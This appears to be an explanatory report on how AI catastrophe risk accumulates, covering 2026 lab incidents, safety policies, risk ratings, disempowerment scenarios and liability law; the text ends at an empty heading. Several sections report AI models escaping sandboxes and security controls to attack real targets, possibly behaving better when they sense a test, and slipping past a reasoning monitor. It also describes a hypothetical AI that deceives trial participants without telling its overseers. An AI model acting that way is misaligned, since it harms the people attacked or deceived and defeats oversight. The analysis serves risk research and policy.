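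Some facts about the incidents are reassuring. No catastrophe followed from any of them, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with one another, pursued goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they had done. The models were running without the safeguards that protect released products, on tasks that called for hacking. Anthropic found in tests that its new monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably catch this behavior.

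The precursor method provides a way to compare both readings. The total risk depends on how often incidents occur and on the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. The 44 incidents that METR documented provide a lot of evidence about how often they occur. If someone had expected only two, the actual number is 22 times as high, and the total risk is also 22 times what they thought if each incident is as dangerous as they assumed.

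Incident counts provide much less information about the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe than about how often incidents occur. By the rule of three, 44 incidents without a catastrophe show only that this chance is probably below about 7 percent. It could be 1 percent or one in 10,000. At 1 percent, 44 more incidents would carry a 36 percent chance of catastrophe, and at one in 10,000 they would carry a 0.4 percent chance. Most people who had not expected so many incidents should therefore raise their estimate of the risk, even though none of the incidents ended in disaster.

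Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it before OpenAI had noticed anything unusual. Anthropic learned of its four cases from later searches of its records. In one of them, an internal research model ended its attack when it recognized that the target was real. But when researchers re-ran the incident, the model kept attacking in most attempts, so Anthropic suspects that the good outcome was luck. One kind of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it would have made the same mistake as the model and concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that safeguards for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another.

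The incidents at different labs are also not fully independent evidence. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one outside company had a role in the testing at all three. If so, part of the problem may lie in that company's test environments, which are easier to fix than the models. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Even so, the mistake showed how the models behave when a safeguard fails, which nobody had known before.

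Near misses can lower later risk if people learn from them. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the test may not predict how its models behave in the real world.

### Whether labs have cut their safety margins

A lab's safety margin might be easier to observe than the probability of catastrophe, and a shrinking margin could warn of danger before any incident. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

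Written safety policies have become looser. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that a February revision dropped this pledge, so that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, already allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

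Clauses that let a lab loosen its safety requirements after a rival releases a dangerous capability make each lab's safety margin depend on its least careful rival. The airlines in *Interdependent Security* are in a similar position, since screening is worth its price to one airline only if the other also screens. A lab can defend the clause by pointing out that its sacrifice would achieve little once a rival had released the capability. But one careless release could loosen the requirements at several labs at once.

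The labs' actions since the summer look more cautious. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet, as Lotz reports. On September 28, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic is delaying pre-training for at least six weeks and will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It has also held back the general release of some newer models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

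An incident can change what a lab thinks is strictly necessary, so not all of these decisions show a wider margin. OpenAI's pause and its decision about Astra responded to models that had already misbehaved, so they may only have restored a margin that had been too thin. Anthropic's delay is a better example of a wider margin, because Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

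Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article by a critic of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The article accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company mentioned the delay in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A new model could therefore help test its successor from the first day, so the two could still share a flaw.

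Investors do not seem to have penalized Anthropic much for the six-week delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. They gained about 7 percent that morning, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors may also have thought six weeks too short to matter. If they do not mind short delays, labs have less excuse for cutting their safety margins than race models assume.

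In Gan's scenario, if all three labs paused for six weeks at the start of the race and continued their safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 71 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take a pause of almost four years, even if safety research stayed equally productive throughout. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would probably require an international agreement, because it is much longer than the American lead over China.

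Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Observers tracking the risk can predict what a lab will do with its next model if it follows a rule they can check, but not from a voluntary pause, which is evidence only of how it handled the last one.

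### The labs' own risk ratings

Anthropic publishes its judgment of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned behavior. The ratings changed in September 2026.

| Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 (July) | Very low |
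| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Low |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | Low |

The early ratings relied on incomplete information. When Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", it did not know that an early version of the model had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low, while admitting to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors mattered little at that model's capability level, but that the same rigor would be insufficient for stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July 24, found no new signs of worrying behavior. Six days later, the company disclosed the first three incidents.

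Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic still thought its arguments "likely" supported "very low", and interprets the change as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence. But the incidents were new evidence about the tests behind the ratings, because Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A clean result should be less reassuring when it comes from a test that has already missed a serious problem.

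The ratings also lack numbers, so nobody can use them to calculate an accumulated probability. Many people would call both a 0.1 percent risk and a 2 percent risk low. If each of the six ratings in the table stood for an independent 0.1 percent risk, the total would be 0.6 percent. If each stood for 2 percent, it would be 11 percent.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and the newest model, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 percent. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. The improvement could be real, or the model could be behaving better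 because it recognizes a test. Anthropic says this makes its models' real-world behavior harder to predict.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the "low" rating for misalignment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but disputes Anthropic's separate judgment that the risk from automated AI research is low. He cites METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If the models are improving that fast, each new one may differ more from those Anthropic has already observed, which would weaken the company's argument from experience with earlier models.

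## When accumulated damage raises the probability of catastrophe

Real greenhouse gas emissions add to both damage and the probability of catastrophe, which the worked example put in separate worlds. Some researchers think ordinary harms from AI could also make a catastrophe more likely.

### Tipping points in the climate

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a slow change in conditions causes an abrupt change in a system. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) cites compelling evidence that rising temperatures or cumulative emissions can push parts of the climate past tipping points. Self-reinforcing feedback then drives the system into a new state that may be hard or impossible to reverse. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) gives the example of the Amazon, where climate change and other human pressures could cause large areas of rainforest to die back in the coming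 decades. *State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels* (2026) reports that shifts in land and vegetation appear in climate models even at the warming levels the Paris Agreement aims for.

Each ton of carbon dioxide therefore does a little damage and moves the climate closer to thresholds whose positions nobody knows. Suppose one threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 5.5°C of warming. Warming of 2.5°C has a 25 percent chance of crossing it. If the world reaches 2.5°C without crossing it, the threshold must lie in the remaining three degrees, so the next degree has a one-in-three chance of crossing it. If that degree doesn't cross it either, the one after has a one-in-two chance.

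In this example, only new warming brings new danger, which makes it a step risk. Lemoine and Traeger (2014) studied this kind of risk in *Watch Your Step*. The policymaker in their economic model learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds to each rise in temperature. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

Holding the temperature steady might not end the danger. Large enough natural variability can tip a system by itself, so time spent in a warmer climate could carry a state risk too. The world may also have crossed a threshold without anyone noticing. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites research suggesting that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, could collapse as much as 1,300 years after passing its tipping point. It assigns medium confidence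 to the claim that the risk of crossing a tipping point rises non-linearly with cumulative emissions, and low confidence to any date for a collapse.

In the delayed-warming variant of Bostrom's "worse global warming", if people did not know where the jump in temperature would happen, each ton emitted would do no damage at the time but would add to the probability of disaster, much as each lab-month does in the worked example. If they knew exactly where it would happen, every ton before the jump would be harmless and the ton that triggered it would do all the damage.

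### Fat tails

Unlikely outcomes can make up most of the expected loss from climate change. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about warming has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose losses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each loss adds 0.5 to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. If each loss were only a quarter as likely as the one before it, the expected loss would be 1.5.

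Weitzman's result also depends on how much people would suffer as their consumption fell toward zero, and the economist William Nordhaus objected that it holds only under special assumptions. If losses have a maximum, the expected loss is finite but depends on that maximum. In the example, the expected loss is 6 if the maximum is about 1,000 and 11 if it is about a million. A loss of 1 or 2 has a 75 percent chance of happening but contributes only 1 to either total, so counting only the likely damage would miss most of the expected loss.

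### Kasirzadeh's accumulative path

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that accumulated damage from AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Most writers on AI risk instead assume what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence pursuing a harmful goal, causes the catastrophe.

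She treats the world as a system of connected parts, including the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance starts in one part, for example when a faulty AI model passes errors to other systems that rely on it. It then spreads through the connections and grows through feedback. As disturbances from different AI systems interact, society becomes less able to correct itself, until even a modest shock could push it over a threshold.

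Her example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, personalized propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids, and private labs use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs led by the United States and China.

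Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading has already made unstable, and riots follow. Because disinformation has destroyed trust, people cannot cooperate to restore order. AI failures spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

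Kasirzadeh compares this path to both the rise in greenhouse gases and the build-up of nuclear weapons. Greenhouse gases are an example of accumulated damage, while nuclear weapons are closer to accumulated probability, because an extra warhead may do no harm but still make a catastrophic war more likely. Her hypothesis combines the two, since each disruption hurts people when it happens and also makes a later collapse more likely.

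She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread around the world, but weak evidence that they can cause irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered.

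Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and its trigger is severe. A simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents could be a disaster even for a healthy society, as could a pathogen designed with AI. The more destructive the trigger, the less we need the earlier damage to explain the collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but she says researchers still need to test it with simulations and find ways to estimate its probability.

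### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always depended on human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and those people can refuse.

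If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that do not. Workers will lose their wages, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will need its citizens less. Some oil-rich states can already largely ignore their citizens because they do not depend on them for taxes. With AI running the police and the army, a government would also have less to fear from protest.

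Losses of influence in one area can then cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend money to change laws and public opinion in favor of more automation. Some remedies only move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on the state at the same time as it stops depending on them.

People might live comfortably for a long time while this happened, and economic growth could hide their loss of influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows a similar path, from widespread use of AI to job losses to people being unable to meet their basic needs.

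Each step on this path does some damage by slightly reducing people's influence. It also leaves them less able to reverse earlier steps, so a permanent loss of influence becomes more likely.

### Replies to both arguments

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that gradual disempowerment would more likely concentrate power in a few people than take it from everyone. Even if human labor became worthless, some humans would still own companies and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. If they earned wages, competition among easily copied systems might push those wages down to subsistence level, or governments could tax them. The notes acknowledge that AI systems with the wrong goals could disempower everyone. They include a guess that, if researchers solved that problem, the disempowerment of all humans would be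 about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This reply relies on states to protect property and collect taxes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a state would have less reason to do either for people it no longer needs. The two sides also partly disagree about which disaster would follow, because most people would lose their influence even if a few owners kept theirs.

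According to the notes, people would also have time to respond to accumulated damage. A sudden takeover by AI might become obvious only when it was too late, but a gradual loss of influence would let people study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it. This is the main advantage of accumulated damage over accumulated probability, but it shrinks if the damage reduces people's ability to respond.

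Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out most of the resistance that earlier technologies met. In 1811 and 1812, for example, the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms that threatened their jobs. American screenwriters have bargained for rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whom AI now threatens may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. He also expects outcomes to vary by place, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

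Resistance does not always work, and Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance can also be dangerous. He warns that the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, much as a rumor that a bank is failing can cause the failure. His objection therefore makes a steady slide less plausible but does not show that the total risk is lower.

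### A model with both kinds of accumulation

Suppose AI development proceeds in rounds, each with a 10 percent chance of a shock such as a large cyberattack. At first, one shock in ten would cause society to collapse, so the risk of catastrophe in the first round is 1 percent. Each round also does some damage, which raises the chance that a later shock causes a collapse by 5 percentage points. The risk per round therefore rises by half a point each time, and reaches 5.5 percent in the tenth round. In general, the risk in round n is

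pₙ = p₁ + a·d·(n − 1)

where d is the damage done in each round and a is the risk that each unit of damage adds to every later round. In the example, p₁ is 1 percent and a·d is half a percentage point.

If the risk per round stayed at 1 percent, the probability of a catastrophe over ten rounds would be about 10 percent. With rising risk, it is about 28 percent. The following table also includes two cases in which society responds to the damage. In one, people repair half of the remaining damage after each round. In the other, the damage does not raise the risk but prompts safeguards that cut the risk by a tenth after each round.

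| What the damage does | Risk in round 10 | Probability over 10 rounds | Probability over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to later risk | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| Raises later risk | 5.5% | 28% | 70% |
| Raises later risk, but people repair half of it each round | 1.5% | 13% | 25% |
| Prompts safeguards that lower later risk | 0.4% | 6% | 8% |

All the numbers are illustrative. Damage from each round raises the risk in every later round, so the extra cumulative hazard grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, whereas a constant risk adds the same hazard each round. Repair makes a large difference because the damage then approaches a limit instead of growing forever.

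The order in which damage occurs also matters, unlike when damage simply adds up. Preventing the first round's damage would lower the ten-round probability from 28.2 to 24.8 percent, because it would make nine later rounds safer. Preventing the same damage in the ninth round would lower it only to 27.8 percent.

The model assumes that each unit of damage adds the same amount of risk. If there is a tipping point instead, damage might add little risk for many rounds and then raise it sharply. The early rounds would then give little warning of the increase.

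### When harm prompts safeguards

Small harms can make a catastrophe less likely if they persuade people to take precautions. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 had some of this effect, since several labs paused or delayed work and strengthened their controls afterwards.

Even a strong response may come too late. Suppose that, in the model with rising risk, people do nothing until the damage is too obvious to ignore, then halve the risk in every later round. If they start after round five, the probability of catastrophe over ten rounds is 12 percent. If they start after round eight, it is 23 percent, which is not much better than if they never respond. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model that combines the climate with public opinion. Society turned against inaction in about 40 percent of simulations, but usually so late that temperatures in 2100 were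 about the same as in simulations where it never did.

People may also fail to notice the harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from widespread, repeated use of AI may get less attention than a single catastrophe, which is easier to imagine and describe. In one illustrative case, a chatbot's answers to a distressed user may each seem reasonable and pass a test for prohibited content, while the conversation as a whole makes the user worse off.

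*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that inattention is only part of the problem. Institutions that see human judgment as slow and expensive have reason to remove it. Voters and officials could keep their formal powers while automated systems made the actual decisions. If that happened, better information about the harm would not be enough, because the people who received it could no longer act on it.

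Safeguards against small harms may also do little to prevent large ones. A lab that fixes a security gap in its test environment makes another break-in less likely, but may do nothing about the tendencies that led its models to attack. Preventing small harms could even increase the danger if it persuaded the lab to give more power to models that still had serious flaws.

### Evidence that could tell the patterns apart

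A record without catastrophe is as poor a guide here as it is for the labs' releases. Someone who initially thought constant and rising risk equally likely would give constant risk a probability of only 56 percent after ten safe rounds.

Better evidence would come from shocks that society survives. If damage is raising the risk, similar shocks should do more harm over time and take longer to recover from. Investigators could compare how long hospitals, banks and power companies took to restore service after cyberattacks of similar size in different years. If safeguards are working, recovery should get faster, and incidents should become rarer or less severe relative to how much people use AI.

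Some climate scientists look for similar warning signs, because a system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. But critics cited in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* argue that random fluctuations can produce the same signs and cause false alarms. *From trends to optimized forecasts* adds that no warning system will be perfect, and that forecasters may also need to know the system's current state, the rules by which it changes and the pressures it will face. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how societies respond to AI.

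To measure gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labor's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. A more direct test would be whether governments and companies can still withdraw an AI system that has served people badly. If they can, delegation is not yet irreversible. If withdrawals become rarer while complaints increase, the argument for gradual disempowerment becomes stronger.

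There is already some evidence of damage to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs in real conversations that chatbots have distorted users' beliefs, values or actions. In conversations that users had rated, signs that they had adopted distorted beliefs increased markedly from June 2025. By November, about 4 percent of interactions showed signs that the user was moderately vulnerable. Severe cases remained relatively rare. The increase could partly reflect changes in who used the chatbot or who chose to rate it. Even if the harm is growing, showing that it makes a catastrophe more likely would require evidence that people who adopt distorted beliefs are less able to notice or resist other dangers, for instance because they trust a chatbot that tells them nothing is wrong.

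Damage could raise the risk of catastrophe in some areas while prompting safeguards in others. If AI agents break into a company's systems, the company knows it has been harmed and can demand a remedy. When public trust declines or people lose influence over institutions, the harm is spread among millions and no individual has a strong reason to act, so the damage seems more likely to keep accumulating.

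## Regulation and liability when the thing to limit is a probability

Governments can limit greenhouse gas emissions with taxes and caps, and courts can make emitters pay for damage. Each of these tools has a counterpart for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

| Tool | For emissions | For the risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | A charge on each ton | A charge on each training run, based on its estimated risk |
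| Cap | A limit on total tons, divided among emitters | A limit on the hazard that each lab, or all labs together, may create |
| Payment for damage | Compensation for the harm that emissions did | Compensation after a catastrophe, or extra damages after a smaller accident |

A government may have no clear sign that a charge on catastrophe risk is too low until the catastrophe happens. With a carbon tax, it can measure emissions and raise the tax if they have not fallen enough.

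### When the loss is more than a company can pay

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that victims can often trace harm from AI to a specific system and the company behind it, whereas harm from emissions is diffuse and hard to trace. This gives lawsuits over AI one advantage over lawsuits about the climate.

A company that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and a precaution lowers its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year. The precaution saves society $5 million a year on average. A company liable for all the damage gains from the precaution if it costs less than $5 million a year.

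*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes liability when a company is "judgment proof", meaning that it does not have enough money to pay what a court orders. Such a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. In one of the paper's examples, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million. The precaution above would be worth $50,000 a year to that utility instead of $5 million.

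Liability might not deter a lab at all from risking an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe destroyed the lab along with everyone else, the lab would already have lost everything a court could take, and nobody would be left to sue. Weil adds that even if the courts still worked, the damages could bankrupt the companies responsible and exceed any plausible insurance coverage.

The incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell shows that negligence can give a stronger incentive to a company with too few assets to cover the harm, because proper care removes its liability. In the example, the utility's expected payment without the precaution is $100,000 a year. The precaution would halve that payment under strict liability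 and eliminate it under negligence, so a precaution costing $80,000 a year would be worthwhile for the utility only under negligence.

Victims who sue for negligence have to show what the company should have done differently. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with AI, partly because US courts do not count "not building the system" as a reasonable precaution. He therefore prefers strict liability. So does the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its model bill would apply strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or add up over any 12-month period, so the bill would cover some accumulated damage, but it would not make a lab liable for taking a grave risk that caused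 no harm.

Shavell considers several remedies for companies that cannot pay:

- **Compulsory insurance.** Premiums make a company pay for the harm it is expected to cause. If insurers can see how careful the company is, they can charge careful companies less. If they cannot, the company may become less careful than it was without insurance, because its own assets are no longer at stake.
- **Minimum assets.** A law can require a company to have enough money to pay for an accident. This excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case, a drawback that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examines further.
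- **Criminal penalties.** The threat of prison can deter people who would otherwise risk only their money.
- **Safety rules.** These work even if the company has no money, but only as well as the regulator can design them. A company that follows them also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may still do too much of the risky activity.

No insurer could pay for human extinction, and no minimum asset requirement would be high enough to cover it. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments are also judgment proof against existential risks.

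### Charging for a catastrophe through smaller harms

Weil wants companies to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation when an AI system causes a smaller harm related to the risk of catastrophe.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people without telling its human overseers. Some of them become ill and sue. The system has turned out to be misaligned, but the harm is survivable and can be compensated. If training and deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would also pay, in punitive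 damages, a millionth of the value of everything that extinction would destroy.

Each victim would receive a share of these punitive damages:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm for which compensation would be impossible, such as the risk of extinction. Cₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and Cₜ is the total expected compensation for all victims. Eₚ measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they lower the risk by only 10 percent. Eₐ is the average of this measure over all injuries.

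If a human life is worth $10 million, extinction would cost about $80 quadrillion, ignoring future generations, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would cost $80 billion. A patient who suffered $2 million of the drug trial's $200 million in harm would receive 1% of that $80 billion, or $800 million, in punitive damages. The award would be $1.6 billion if the patient's injury was twice as closely linked to the catastrophe as the average injury.

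Punitive damages only work for very small risks. At the same value per life, damages for a 1 percent chance of extinction would be $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for a chance of at most one in 80,000. Above that level, the company couldn't pay the full damages, which is the problem punitive damages were meant to solve.

A dangerous system might also never cause a smaller harm before a catastrophe. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of causing one, a company that paid N whenever that happened would pay only a tenth of N on average. The formula corrects for this if Cₜ is the compensation people would have expected beforehand, because the victims' shares then add up to ten times N. But Weil suggests estimating Cₜ from the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction.

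Weil concedes, in a reply to a reader, that his proposal would not work very well if AI company leaders expected warning shots to be rare. He also accepts that it could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants courts to give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the catastrophe, so that companies pay most for injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. However, a company that prevented all such injuries would pay nothing.

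Trout makes four objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Harms related to an uninsurable catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the relationship case by case, with widely varying results. The signal to companies would be so indirect that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

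Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A company that underestimated the danger would have to persuade a more cautious insurer before it could train or deploy a model. But an insurer prices only the claims it might have to pay, so if it expected few warning shots, it could offer a cheap policy for a very dangerous model.

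Other legal scholars think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators can act. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risk that companies impose on others.

### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes charging companies before any harm has happened. Developers that train models above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. He compares this to a Pigouvian tax, which makes a polluter pay for the harm it does to others.

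The US government once charged nuclear plants a poorly designed fee for similar protection. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

To estimate the risk of AI training runs, Trout proposes surveying experts, including the companies. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others would say. The government would pay more for answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, an expert who believes that most of the others are answering honestly does best by being honest too. A company would still want to understate its own risk, so its answers could be left out when the government calculated that company's fee.

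This method could bring out what experts privately believe. It could not correct a mistake that most of them shared.

Even with perfect estimates, the government would have to base the fee on cumulative hazard, because percentage points of probability cannot be divided among labs the way tons of carbon can.

### When every act passes the test

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) describes a problem with limiting the risk of each act separately. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose shooting him is permissible if he is attacking them deliberately but wrong if he is innocent. Nobody can be certain which is true, so a rule might allow the shot if he is at least 95 percent likely to be guilty.

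Now suppose two such skiers are on different slopes, each 96 percent likely to be guilty. The rule allows a rescuer to shoot either one. But if their guilt is independent, the chance that both are guilty is only 92 percent, so the rule forbids shooting both.

This problem comes from the threshold. Someone who weighs the lives each shot would save against the chance of killing an innocent person avoids it, because expected gains and losses both add up across shots. A regulator could weigh each training run the same way, but would have to put a value on both its benefits and its risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) thinks researchers need to do more work on measuring the benefits before such comparisons can be effective.

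A risk threshold applied to each AI model has the same weakness. If a regulator allowed any model with less than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, ten models with independent 4 percent risks would all pass, and together they would have a 34 percent chance of causing at least one. The Oxford initiative notes that scholars often discuss how individual companies manage risk, while society accepts the combined risk from all of them.

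### Four hundred reactors

A strict limit on each nuclear reactor can still allow accidents fairly often across all reactors. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, aims for no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A reactor that exactly met this goal would have a 0.4 percent chance of such an accident over 40 years. If all of the roughly 400 reactors in the world today exactly met it, there would be an accident about every 25 years.

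The record is roughly in line with the goal. Commercial reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the goal would imply two core-damage accidents. Three major ones have occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If accidents were independent and happened at exactly the target rate, the chance of three or more would be about 32 percent.

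The record looks worse if we count reactors instead of accidents. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which makes five in total. At the target rate, the chance of five or more independent meltdowns would be only about 5 percent. But the three at Fukushima were not independent, because the same tsunami knocked out their cooling. Counting smaller fuel melts, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France, would make the record worse still.

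This is only a rough check, since the goal applies to American plants and the NRC adopted it after Three Mile Island. But it shows why people who live near one reactor and people who care about the whole world might judge the same limit differently. Societies have survived these accidents and changed their reactors afterward. They couldn't do the same after an AI catastrophe that nobody could recover from, so a rate of one in 25 years would be too high.

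### Limits in proposals for AI

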